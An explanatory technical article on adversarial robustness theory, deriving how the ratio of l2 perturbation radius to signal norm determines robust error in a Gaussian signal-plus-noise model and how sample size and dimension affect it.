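# Perturbation radius and signal strength: how the l2 threat model determines robust error

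## Robust error, the l2 ball and the signal-plus-noise model

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, often by too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns the wrong label. The field of adversarial robustness studies how often such alterations succeed and how to train classifiers that withstand them. The success rate depends on how large an alteration the attacker may make, and much of the theory measures that size by Euclidean length. In models simple enough to solve exactly, the success rate depends on how this length compares with the length of the signal, the part of the input that differs between the classes.

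Security researchers met the problem early in spam filters and malware detectors (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*). For neural networks, the usual starting point is *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which searched for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that would flip an image classifier's label. Surprisingly, a point very close to a correctly classified image could get a different label, and on some datasets the human eye could not tell the altered images from the originals (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*).

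In the 2013 search, the length of the change was the result. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead fixed the set of allowed changes in advance and looked for a classifier that is robust to all of them. Researchers now call such a set a threat model. It makes the attacker's power explicit, though a ball of fixed radius only roughly approximates what people perceive as similar.

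### Clean error and robust error

Write an input as a vector x of d numbers (pixel values, say) and its true label as y, which is +1 or −1 when there are two classes. The classifier f computes a score g(x) and returns the score's sign. The l2 norm of a vector v is its Euclidean length, ‖v‖ = √(v₁² + … + v_d²), and the l2 ball of radius α around x contains every point within that distance of x:

B(x, α) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ α}

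The number α is the perturbation radius. Clean error is the probability that the classifier gets an untouched input wrong. Robust error is the probability that at least one point in the ball gets the wrong label:

clean error = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

robust error at α = P[ some x′ in B(x, α) has f(x′) ≠ y ]

Schmidt and colleagues give the same definition with an arbitrary perturbation set in place of the ball. The adversary knows the classifier and the true label, and picks a new x′ for each input. The probability is still taken over ordinary inputs, so the classifier has to be stable around typical data but can give any output elsewhere. The definition also holds y fixed while x moves, which makes sense only if α is too small to change the input's true class. Mądry and colleagues found perturbations of handwritten digits, at an l2 radius of 4, that were large enough to mislead people as well.

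At α = 0 the ball contains only x, so robust error equals clean error. A larger ball contains every point in a smaller one, including any x′ that the classifier mislabels, so robust error never falls as α grows.

A point's margin is its distance to the decision boundary, positive if the classifier labels the point correctly and negative if not. Robust error at α is the probability that the margin is at most α. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 test points are misclassified and another 130 are classified correctly but lie within 0.5 of the boundary. Clean error is then 2%, and robust error at α = 0.5 is 15% because it also counts those 130 points.

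Stability alone does not guarantee a low robust error. No perturbation can change the output of a classifier that always returns +1, but when the classes are balanced its robust error is one half at every radius.

### Adversarial training and the search for the worst point

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss on the training inputs. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst point near each training input:

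minimise over the weights: average over i of max { loss(x′, yᵢ) : x′ in B(xᵢ, α) }

Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, describe adversarial training as a loop. Each iteration holds the weights fixed and finds, for every training input, the point in its ball with the highest loss. It then takes one gradient step on the weights, using those points as the training data. The next iteration finds the worst points again because they move when the weights change.

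Their version uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y g(x))), as a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes, which has zero gradient almost everywhere and so can't be minimized by gradient descent. The loss falls as y g(x) rises, so the point in the ball with the highest loss also has the lowest y g(x), and it is misclassified if any point in the ball is.

The worst point depends on the weights, but the outer step ignores this dependence when it updates them. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues concede that neither condition holds exactly for their networks, and rely on the observation that the adversarial loss still fell steadily in training.

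Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy report that training on adversarial examples was impractical when Szegedy and colleagues first tried it, because the inner search cost too much. The usual search today is projected gradient descent:

1. Start from a random point in the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeping the weights fixed, and take a short step in the direction that raises the loss.
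3. If the step has left the ball, return to the nearest point of the ball. For an l2 ball this means shrinking the total displacement δ to length α, by multiplying it by α/‖δ‖.

The search repeats the last two steps a set number of times. Careful evaluators also run it from several random starts and keep the worst result. (The name says "descent" because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

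If the search finds a misclassified point, the classifier is not robust at that input, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is robust. The loss of a neural network has many local maxima inside the ball, and a search that reaches one may miss a higher one. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times on each of five images per dataset and found maxima with very similar loss values. They took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that it does not rule out isolated higher maxima.

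Their own tables show how much measured accuracy depends on the strength of the search. These experiments limited the change to each pixel rather than the l2 length, but the same reasoning applies to l2. With the same weights and radius, one network for handwritten digits kept 93.2% accuracy against a 40-step search from a single start and 89.3% against a 100-step search from 20 starts. The difference was larger for a photograph classifier that they trained against a one-step attack. Its 95.1% accuracy against that attack would have suggested an excellent defence, but it scored 0.0% against a seven-step search.

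This has happened repeatedly. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, reported that attackers had already broken over half of the defences in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. An attack therefore gives only a lower bound on robust error. An upper bound needs a certificate, a proof that no point in the ball changes the label. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that exact proofs are computationally hard for common networks and that proofs that take less computation often fail to certify robust inputs. For a large network, the true robust error may lie anywhere between the bounds, which is a good reason to begin with a data model where it can be found without a search.

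### A model with a known signal

The standard choice is a signal plus noise:

x = yμ + ξ

In the signal-plus-noise model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yμ + ξ. The vector μ is fixed, and the d coordinates of the noise vector ξ are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The class means are μ and −μ, so the signal norm ‖μ‖ is half the distance between them.

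Schmidt and colleagues use exactly this model. Wang and colleagues allow other light-tailed noise and some wrong labels. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, lets the noise spread further in some directions than in others. Real images do not come with a known μ, but the model is useful because it makes the calculations possible.

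The model contains two lengths that are easy to confuse. The signal norm is ‖μ‖. The input norm is ‖x‖, the length of a whole data point, and its square averages

‖μ‖² + dσ²

because each of the d coordinates contributes σ² of noise. In high dimension the noise term usually dominates, and the input norm is then about σ√d.

When d = 1000, ‖μ‖ = 5 and σ = 1, the average squared length of an input is 25 + 1000 = 1025, so a typical input has length about 32. A perturbation of size α = 0.5 is about 1.6% of that length and 10% of the signal norm ‖μ‖.

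The 10% figure is the relevant one for classification. Along the direction of μ, an input is on average 5 units from the origin, with a spread of 1. The other 999 directions account for 999 of the 1025 units of squared length and contain no information about the class. They lengthen the input but don't make it harder to attack, because an adversary who knows μ can apply the whole 0.5 perturbation along μ. If d rises to 100,000 with everything else unchanged, the input norm grows to about 316, so the same perturbation is 0.16% of the input but still 10% of the signal.

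When α reaches 5, the adversary can subtract yμ from every input. This leaves only noise, with the same distribution for both classes, so no classifier can do better than random guessing. The perturbation is still less than 16% of the input's length.

This is why theorems in this area usually carry a condition on the radius. Kumano requires α < ‖μ‖. Wang and colleagues require α ≤ ‖μ‖ and call the condition mild because adversarial perturbations are supposed to be imperceptible. That justification seems insufficient, because whether people notice a change depends on the whole image and on human eyesight. A change can be small relative to the image but larger than the signal, so the condition is mild only if ‖μ‖ is large.

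Other papers do measure the attack against the input. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) defines a "genuinely small" attack as one much smaller than the average norm of a data point. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) requires any practically relevant defence to withstand perturbations about as long as the noise, which for l2 means about σ√d. By that standard, a robust linear classifier exists only if ‖μ‖/σ is of order √d. In the example, √d is 31.6 and ‖μ‖/σ is 5, so robustness would be out of reach, although a perturbation of 0.5 leaves nine tenths of the signal in place. The two calculations are compatible because they assume different perturbation radii, one more than sixty times the other.

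The noise-length standard requires robustness to deliberate changes of length 31.6, which amounts to requiring that the label not depend on the signal. The two class means are only 10 apart, so a change of that length made entirely along μ would carry an input from one class far beyond the centre of the other. There is some sense in the standard, since if random noise of this length does no harm, one might want a deliberate change of the same length to do none either. But random noise spreads over all 1,000 directions and puts only about one unit along μ.

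Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already shown that when the means of two classes are close together, any linear classifier with low clean error must have low robustness. This result depends on the signal through the distance between the means, which is 2‖μ‖, and does not involve the input norm.

Measuring a perturbation against the input norm rather than the signal norm makes less difference when the signal is a large part of the input. Schmidt and colleagues work with ‖μ‖ close to √d. With σ = 1, the input norm is then about 1.4 times the signal norm, so a perturbation that is small relative to one is also small relative to the other.

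### Why theorists favour l2

Mądry and colleagues mostly limited how much each pixel could change, and many image experiments still do. Theorists often prefer the l2 ball for two mathematical reasons.

Rotating the l2 ball leaves it unchanged, and the same is true of Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction. The best achievable robust error therefore depends on μ only through its length. Kumano uses this symmetry to study a family of tasks, giving each task its own random rotation of the data while keeping the perturbation radius fixed. A per-pixel limit breaks the symmetry, so it also matters whether the signal is concentrated in a few coordinates or spread over many.

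The l2 norm is also its own dual. Consider a linear classifier, with score w·x for a weight vector w. The dual norm of w measures how far a perturbation of length 1 can move that score, and for l2 it is simply ‖w‖. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, uses this to collapse the inner search of adversarial training. A perturbation of length at most α can shift the score by any amount between −α‖w‖ and α‖w‖, so a search over a ball in d dimensions becomes a search over a single number. The worst perturbation for an input with label y is −yαw/‖w‖, a step of length α straight towards the boundary, and after it

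y(w·x′) = w·μ + y(w·ξ) − α‖w‖

The noise term has standard deviation σ‖w‖, so the noise and the attack both scale with ‖w‖. When the margin is divided by ‖w‖, the attack reduces it by exactly α for every input, whatever the weights are.

Robust error also doesn't depend on the choice of units. Recording pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 multiplies α, ‖μ‖ and σ by 255 but changes no label, so robust error can depend on these lengths only through their ratios. Two of these are the perturbation ratio r = α/‖μ‖, which is 0.1 in the example, and the signal-to-noise ratio ‖μ‖/σ, which is 5. Together they determine the lowest robust error that a classifier built with full knowledge of μ can achieve.

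## The lowest robust error any classifier can reach

An l2 adversary lowers the margin of a linear classifier by exactly α on every input. In the signal-plus-noise model, this gives an exact formula for the classifier's robust error. No classifier, linear or not, has lower robust error in this model than the best linear one.

### The robust error of a linear classifier

Take a linear classifier with weight vector w and divide its score by ‖w‖, so that the score measures distance from the boundary. Before any attack, an input with label y has the margin

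y(w·x)/‖w‖ = a‖μ‖ + z

Here a = w·μ/(‖w‖‖μ‖) is the alignment, the cosine of the angle between w and μ. It is 1 when the weights point along the signal and 0 when they are perpendicular to it. The component of the noise along w is z, which is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, whatever the direction of w.

The attack brings the average margin down to a‖μ‖ − α, and the classifier fails when the noise takes the margin below zero. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t. Then

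robust error = Φ(−(a‖μ‖ − α)/σ) = Φ(−(‖μ‖/σ)(a − r))

where r = α/‖μ‖ is the perturbation ratio. With perfect alignment this becomes Φ(−(‖μ‖/σ)(1 − r)), and with α = 0 it is the clean error, Φ(−a‖μ‖/σ).

*Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* derives a more general version for classifiers that add a constant to the score. The constant shifts the boundary off the midpoint between the classes, which lowers the error on one class and raises it on the other. When a > r, the increase is larger than the decrease, so the best constant is zero. Simulations in the same paper, with linear classifiers trained on 361-dimensional data, agreed closely with the formula.

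A linear classifier's robust error is below one half, the error of chance, only if its alignment a exceeds the perturbation ratio r. At r = 0.1, an alignment just over 0.1 is enough, and at r = 0.5, the weights must lie within 60 degrees of the signal. A classifier whose alignment is below r does worse than one that always gives the same answer. How much alignment training can achieve depends on the dimension and the number of examples.

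The ratio determines this threshold, but the error also depends on ‖μ‖/σ. In the table, r = 0.5 and σ = 1 throughout, so α is always half the signal norm.

| Signal norm ‖μ‖ | Clean error, a = 1 | Robust error, a = 1 | Robust error, a = 0.8 | Robust error, a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 31% | 38% | 54% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 6.7% | 18% | 62% |
| 6 | about one in a billion | 0.13% | 3.6% | 73% |

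When the alignment is above the threshold, a stronger signal lowers the robust error, even though the perturbation grows with the signal. Below the threshold, a stronger signal raises the robust error, as the last column shows. The classifier with a = 0.4 and ‖μ‖ = 6 misclassifies 0.8% of unperturbed inputs, but an adversary can raise its error to 73%. So when the signal is strong, a low clean error is not evidence that the alignment is above the threshold.

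### Why no classifier does better

A neural network can draw a curved boundary, so one might hope that it could do better than a linear classifier. In this model it can't. The proof uses an adversary who ignores the classifier and simply moves every input by α along the signal, towards the other class:

x′ = x − yαμ/‖μ‖ = y(1 − r)μ + ξ

1. The moved inputs follow the same model with a shorter signal. The class means are now (1 − r)μ and −(1 − r)μ, which are 2(‖μ‖ − α) apart, and the noise is unchanged.
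2. On these inputs the lowest possible error belongs to the Bayes classifier, which gives the more probable label at each point. The logarithm of the ratio of the two class densities is 2(1 − r)μ·x/σ², so the Bayes classifier returns the sign of μ·x. Its error is Φ(−(‖μ‖ − α)/σ).
3. Robust error counts the worst perturbation of each input, so it is at least as high as the error under this one.

Every classifier therefore has a robust error of at least Φ(−(‖μ‖ − α)/σ), and a perfectly aligned linear classifier achieves this minimum. The bound holds regardless of the classifier's complexity or the amount of training data.

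When α ≥ ‖μ‖, the adversary can remove the signal altogether, and every classifier has a robust error of at least one half.

Knowing the weights helps an adversary only when the classifier is misaligned, because a push along w then lowers the margin by the full α, while a push along μ lowers it by only aα. For the classifier with a = 0.4 and ‖μ‖ = 6, the push along w causes an error of 73% and the push along μ causes 11.5%. The simplified formula for robust error in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* multiplies α by the alignment, so it describes only the weaker attack and contradicts the paper's own general formula.

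Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, reach the same lower bound by pairing up inputs. If two inputs from different classes lie within 2α of each other, the balls of radius α around them overlap. The adversary can then move both inputs to the same point, where the classifier gives only one answer and so gets at least one of them wrong. Suppose each of two classes has 100 equally likely inputs, and 30 such pairs exist with no input in more than one pair. Every classifier then fails on at least 30 of the 200 inputs, a robust error of at least 15%.

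For continuous distributions the pairing becomes a problem in optimal transport, which studies the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Here it costs nothing to match two inputs whose balls overlap, and 1 to match two whose balls do not. If C is the lowest average cost of matching one class to the other, and the classes are equally likely, Bhagoji and colleagues prove that

lowest robust error = (1 − C)/2

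In the example, 70 of every 100 matches have a cost of 1, so C = 0.7 and the formula again gives 15%. The result is exact when the classifier can be any function, and it requires almost no assumptions about the data. For Gaussian classes, Bhagoji and colleagues move the means together and pair the points that coincide. The resulting bound equals the error of the best linear classifier, so both the pairing and the classifier are optimal.

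These transport bounds apply to the 0-1 loss, which counts mistakes. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends them to other losses, including cross-entropy, which is common in training.

### Unequal classes and wrong labels

With equal classes, the classifier that is best under attack is also the best without one. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, show that this stops being true when one class is larger. Let π be the probability that y = +1, and let q = ln((1 − π)/π), which is positive when the −1 class is larger. For σ = 1 and α < ‖μ‖, they prove that an optimal robust classifier is

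f(x) = sign((1 − r)μ·x − q/2)

This is the Bayes classifier for data with the shorter signal (1 − r)μ, and its robust error is the Bayes error for those data. Dividing the expression by 1 − r shows that the attack moves the boundary as much as increasing the imbalance from q to q/(1 − r) would. At r = 0.5 the effective log-odds double, so the boundary moves further toward the smaller class.

Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with ‖μ‖ = 1, α = 0.5 and one input in five from the +1 class. By their formulas, the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest clean error, gets 11.2% of inputs wrong without an attack and 20.8% with one. The optimal robust classifier has error rates of 13.7% and 18.6%. Always answering −1 would give 20% error in both cases, so under attack the Bayes classifier does slightly worse than ignoring the input.

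Their proof has to cover whole regions because the best robust prediction at a point depends on the predictions nearby. They show this with three Gaussian classes on a line, with 30% of the data in the middle class and 35% in each of the others. The middle class is the most probable label at the centre, but predicting it there creates two boundaries for the adversary to exploit, so in this example a classifier that never predicts the middle class has lower robust error than one that does.

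An adversary can succeed on any input in the misclassified region or within α of it. Gaussian distributions have a property called isoperimetry: among all regions with a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when it expands by α. For two classes, Dobriban and colleagues therefore replace each of the classifier's two regions with a half-space. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, shows that these half-spaces overlap enough to be trimmed into a linear classifier. The new classifier's clean and robust errors are no higher than the original's, so no network can avoid the trade-off in the example above.

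They also try to show that any nearly optimal robust classifier must be nearly linear. This result covers only one-dimensional data and compares a classifier's robust error with the lowest clean error, which is below even the best classifier's robust error, so it is much weaker than the theorem about the optimum. The main result is easier to prove by moving the means. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) takes this approach for unequal classes, but limits the perturbation of each coordinate instead of using an l2 ball.

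Wang and colleagues return to equal classes but let each label be wrong with probability β. Their noise has independent, light-tailed coordinates with mean zero, and its density p is strongly log-concave, which means that log p curves downwards at least as sharply as it does for some Gaussian. For α < ‖μ‖ they prove that every classifier satisfies

robust error ≥ β + ((1 − 2β)/4) ∫ min{p(ξ), p(ξ + v)} dξ, with v = 2(1 − r)μ

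The first term is there because no classifier can predict which labels are wrong. The integral measures how much the two classes overlap after the adversary has moved each towards the other by α. When α ≥ ‖μ‖, the lower bound is one half.

With Gaussian noise the integral equals 2Φ(−(‖μ‖ − α)/σ), so at β = 0 the bound is half of the exact optimum. Wang and colleagues describe this as recovering the optimum of Dobriban and colleagues up to a scaling factor. The factor of two is lost in their proof and is not inherent to the problem, since the moving-means argument gives (1 − 2β)/2 in front of the same integral. For β = 0.1, ‖μ‖ = 3, α = 1.5 and σ = 1, their bound is 12.7% and the moving-means bound is 15.3%. A perfectly aligned linear classifier has a robust error of 16.0%, so in this case no other classifier can improve on it by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

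### Perturbations that change the true label

All of these results assume that the label stays fixed when the adversary moves the input. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) object in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* that the true label may change too. Two nearby inputs can have different true labels, and a classifier that labels both correctly must change its prediction somewhere between them, which the usual definition counts as a lack of robustness.

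Their alternative uses a reference classifier g, such as human judgement. A perturbation counts as adversarial only if three things hold:

- the classifier agrees with g on the original input;
- g gives the same answer before and after the perturbation;
- the classifier disagrees with g afterwards.

The adversarial risk is the probability that such a perturbation exists within the radius. Suggala and colleagues prove that if g is a Bayes classifier, minimising clean error plus any non-negative multiple of this risk yields a Bayes classifier. So under their definition, there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

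Under the revised definition, the natural reference in the signal-plus-noise model is the sign of μ·x. A linear classifier perfectly aligned with μ always agrees with this reference, so it has zero adversarial risk at every radius α, even when α is larger than ‖μ‖. The perturbation ratio therefore doesn't affect the best classifier's adversarial risk.

Suggala and colleagues also give a condition under which the usual definition leads to the same classifier. The condition is that the Bayes classifier's prediction almost never changes within α of an input. They tested it on two separated squares of data in which 30% of the labels disagreed with the Bayes classifier. The trained linear classifier's clean error stayed at 30% until the radius reached the distance from a square to the boundary, and could rise at larger radii.

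Gaussian classes violate this condition at every positive radius because some inputs always fall near the boundary. Suggala and colleagues prove that in such cases, minimising standard risk plus weighted adversarial risk gives a classifier that is not Bayes optimal if the weight is large enough. This is compatible with the absence of a trade-off for equal Gaussian classes because their adversarial risk counts only inputs that the attack turns from right to wrong. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no such inputs, so a large enough weight makes it the best choice. When the weight is one, the sum is the ordinary robust error, which the Bayes classifier minimises for equal Gaussian classes.

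A less drastic change is to limit movement along the signal separately. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* keeps the overall radius α but lets the adversary move at most a distance s along μ. In one example, ‖μ‖ = 4, σ = 1, α = 5.7 and s = 1.2. The radius is larger than the signal norm, so no classifier can beat chance against an adversary limited only by α. With the extra limit, a perfectly aligned classifier fails on 0.26% of inputs.

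The extra limit reduces error much less for a classifier that is even slightly misaligned. The adversary can direct most of the 5.7 perturbation at right angles to μ, which changes the classifier's score without changing the true signal. At an alignment of 0.9, the paper's formula gives an error of 46%.

In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) study an adversary that cannot move inputs along the signal. They call an attack consistent if it leaves the true score unchanged, which for a linear rule means the perturbation is orthogonal to the true weight vector. This is stricter than preserving the label, since many perturbations change the score without changing its sign. The error rate under consistent attacks is therefore a lower bound on vulnerability to label-preserving attacks.

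Their data form a single Gaussian cloud that the true rule cuts in two, so there are no separate class means. A consistent attack can use only the part of the classifier's weight vector perpendicular to the true one. When the true rule determines every label, an l2 adversary restricted to consistent attacks of radius α causes the same error as an unrestricted adversary of radius α√(1 − a²), where a is the alignment between the two vectors. A perfectly aligned classifier is therefore immune to consistent attacks, but this protection weakens quickly as alignment falls. The effective radius is 44% of α at an alignment of 0.9 and 87% at 0.5.

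Vilucchio and colleagues also find that at a fixed radius, consistent attacks exist for almost every input as the dimension grows, unless the alignment is perfect. This result depends on their scaling of the data, which keeps the typical input length near 1. The noise in each coordinate therefore shrinks as 1/√d, and a fixed α becomes many times larger than σ. If α/σ is held constant, the probability in their formula does not depend on the dimension. With α = σ and an alignment of 0.5, it is 61% for every d.

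The same restriction is easy to apply to two classes with means μ and −μ. An attack at right angles to the signal lowers the margin by α√(1 − a²), so the error is

Φ(−(a‖μ‖ − α√(1 − a²))/σ)

Under the restricted definition, a classifier can beat chance only if its alignment exceeds r/√(1 + r²), instead of r. The two thresholds are almost identical at r = 0.1, and at r = 0.5 the threshold falls only from 0.5 to 0.45. At r = 2, robustness is impossible under the usual definition, whereas the restricted one requires an alignment above 0.89. The objection therefore matters most when the radius is at least comparable to the signal. At small ratios, a misaligned classifier is vulnerable under either definition.

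### Beyond Gaussian classes

For other distributions there is usually no formula for the best robust classifier, but it is possible to bound how far its boundary lies from that of the Bayes classifier. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove that within any bounded region the distance is at most

- a constant times √α, if the Bayes boundary may have corners;
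- a constant times α, if the Bayes boundary is smooth.

The distance is the greatest gap between the two classifiers' regions, so it covers the worst place on the boundary, not just the average. The classifier can be any function. The main assumption about the data is that the difference between the class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary, so one class becomes clearly more probable farther away. Without this assumption, the classes could be almost equally likely over a wide area, and the boundary could move a long way with little increase in error.

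The proof supposes that the robust classifier's region extends a distance D beyond the Bayes boundary, and cuts a ball out of the region at the furthest point. Inputs inside the ball more often belong to the other class, so reclassifying them reduces error by an amount per unit of volume proportional to D. The cut also creates new boundary for the adversary to exploit. If the ball has to be about as small as D to avoid crossing the Bayes boundary, this adds error of about dα/D per unit of volume. When D is much larger than √(dα), the cut reduces error overall, so the original classifier cannot have been optimal. Near a smooth boundary, a ball of fixed size fits, so the added error falls to about dα per unit of volume and the bound on D tightens.

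Earlier work by two of the same authors gave a bound proportional to α^(1/(d+2)), which is almost uninformative in high dimension. At d = 1000 and α = 0.01, this factor is 0.995, compared with 0.1 for the square root of α. The new bounds still depend on the dimension. In the smooth case, the constant is proportional to d when the other properties of the densities stay fixed. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for a finite set of training examples, but the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the dimension.

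The Gaussian model agrees with the rate for smooth boundaries. With σ = 1 and unequal classes, the boundary in Dobriban and colleagues' formula moves by |q|α/(2‖μ‖(‖μ‖ − α)), which is nearly proportional to α when r is small. With equal classes the boundary does not move, but robust error can still rise a great deal because more inputs come within the adversary's reach. For example, when ‖μ‖ = σ = 1, raising α from 0 to 0.5 increases the best classifier's robust error from 15.9% to 31%.

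## How dimension and sample size enter

The formula for robust error, Φ(−(‖μ‖/σ)(a − r)), does not contain the dimension d. Someone who knew μ could align the weights with it exactly (a = 1) and get the same robust error in ten dimensions as in ten million. But a learner has to estimate μ from examples. Each dimension adds a little error to the estimate, and together these errors lower the alignment a.

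### The alignment of an estimated signal

Multiplying a training input by its label gives yx = μ + yξ, which is a noisy copy of the signal. The averaging classifier uses the mean of n such copies as its weight vector:

w = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ = μ + e

The estimation error e has independent Gaussian coordinates with standard deviation σ/√n. Its effect on the alignment follows in three steps.

1. Along μ, or any other single direction, the error is only about σ/√n. This is usually small next to ‖μ‖, so w·μ ≈ ‖μ‖².
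2. The squared length of e is a sum of d terms that average σ²/n each, so it is about dσ²/n. In high dimension nearly all of this length is perpendicular to μ.
3. The squared length of w is therefore about ‖μ‖² + dσ²/n. Dividing w·μ by ‖w‖‖μ‖ gives

a ≈ ‖μ‖/√(‖μ‖² + dσ²/n)

For a given signal and noise level, the averaging classifier's alignment depends on n and d only through n/d. For signals of length √d, Schmidt and colleagues prove that the alignment is at least (2√n − 1)/(2√n + 4σ) with high probability. This bound is looser than the approximation. At n = 100 and σ = 10, for instance, the bound is 0.32 and the approximation is 0.71.

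Bhagoji and colleagues derive the lowest robust error that any learning rule can reach from n examples when μ is random, with independent Gaussian coordinates, so that no direction is more likely than another. Their formula covers any norm, and for an l2 ball in high dimension it reduces to the robust error of the averaging classifier, as long as that is below one half. A neural network trained on the same examples could therefore do better only with prior information about where μ points. As n grows, the averaging classifier's excess over the lowest robust error that any classifier can achieve shrinks in proportion to d/n. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) prove in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* that this is the best possible rate.

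### How many examples each kind of error requires

The clean error is Φ(−a‖μ‖/σ). When estimation noise dominates, meaning that dσ²/n is much larger than ‖μ‖², the alignment is about (‖μ‖/σ)√(n/d) and the clean error is about Φ(−(‖μ‖²/σ²)√(n/d)). A small clean error then requires

n well above dσ⁴/‖μ‖⁴

Under attack, the classifier beats chance only if a > r. Substituting the alignment and solving for n gives

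n > dσ²r²/(‖μ‖²(1 − r²))

Both requirements are proportional to d. The ratio of the robust requirement to the clean one is (α/σ)²/(1 − r²), so the robust requirement is larger when the perturbation radius α exceeds σ√(1 − r²). For small r, this threshold is approximately σ, the noise level in a single coordinate.

If the ratio r stays fixed while the signal grows, the robust requirement becomes larger than the clean one by a factor that grows as (‖μ‖/σ)². Without an attack, the necessary alignment falls towards zero as the signal grows, because even a poorly aligned classifier picks up enough of a strong signal to outweigh the noise. With an attack at fixed r, the perturbation grows along with the signal, so the alignment still has to exceed r.

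The same algebra gives the number of examples for any target error. Let t be the number for which Φ(−t) equals the target, so t = 2.33 for an error of 1%. The clean error reaches the target at an alignment of tσ/‖μ‖, and the robust error reaches it at r + tσ/‖μ‖. To get an alignment of a, the averaging classifier needs

n = (dσ²/‖μ‖²) · a²/(1 − a²)

If r + tσ/‖μ‖ is 1 or more, no amount of data is enough.

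### A worked case

The figures in this example are calculated from the formulas above, not taken from a published experiment. Let ‖μ‖ = 5, σ = 1 and n = 100. At d = 1,000, the alignment is about 0.85, the clean error is about one in 80,000, and the robust error at r = 0.1 is about one in 10,000.

At d = 18,000 the alignment drops to about 0.35. The clean error is then 4%, but the robust error is 11% at r = 0.1 and 60% at r = 0.4. A classifier that used the true μ would have a robust error of 0.13% at r = 0.4.

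The table keeps d = 18,000 and varies the number of examples.

| Examples n | Alignment a | Clean error | Robust error, r = 0.1 | Robust error, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 34% | 53% | 94% |
| 30 | 0.20 | 16% | 31% | 84% |
| 100 | 0.35 | 4% | 11% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.007% | 0.05% | 3.5% |

For these values dσ⁴/‖μ‖⁴ is 29, so 100 examples are enough for a fairly low clean error. Beating chance under attack takes 8 examples at r = 0.1 and 138 at r = 0.4. To reach 1% error, the averaging classifier needs about 200 examples without an attack, 340 at r = 0.1 and 2,140 at r = 0.4.

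### The √d gap

Schmidt and colleagues proved that a gap of this kind exists for every learning algorithm. They used the l-infinity threat model, in which the adversary can change each coordinate by at most ε. They set ‖μ‖ = √d, so that a typical coordinate of μ has size about 1, and let the noise level σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4). They proved three results in this regime, for suitable constants in the noise level.

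- A single example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%, with high probability.
- The averaging classifier has a robust error of at most 1% if n ≥ 64ε²√d, for ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. For smaller ε, one example is again enough.
- If n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is almost chance. The expectation includes a random draw of μ.

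For a fixed ε, then, robust learning takes about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, give or take the logarithm.

The l2 requirements recover this gap. With ‖μ‖² = d and σ² = c²√d, the clean requirement becomes n well above c⁴, which does not involve d, and the robust requirement becomes n > c²√d · r²/(1 − r²). A change of ε in every coordinate has length ε√d, which is ε times the signal norm, so r = ε and the robust requirement grows as ε²√d. The l-infinity adversary is slightly weaker than an l2 adversary with radius ε√d. When the weights look like Gaussian noise, the l-infinity adversary moves the score about 80% as far, which changes the constant but not the power of d.

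With c = 1/2 and r = 0.25, for instance, one training example gives a clean error below one in 20,000 at both d = 10,000 and d = 1,000,000, but the number of examples needed to beat chance under an l2 attack rises from 2 to 17 between those two dimensions.

The lower bound has a short proof, which compares what the learner knows about μ with what the adversary can remove.

1. Draw each coordinate of μ from a standard Gaussian. After n examples, the learner's best guess at μ is the average of the yᵢxᵢ, shrunk by the factor n/(n + σ²).
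2. Given the training data, a new input from the +1 class is Gaussian around this guess, and one from the −1 class is Gaussian around its negative.
3. If no coordinate of the guess exceeds ε, the adversary can subtract the guess from inputs of the +1 class and add it to inputs of the −1 class. Both classes then have the same distribution given the training data, so every classifier has an expected error of at least one half.

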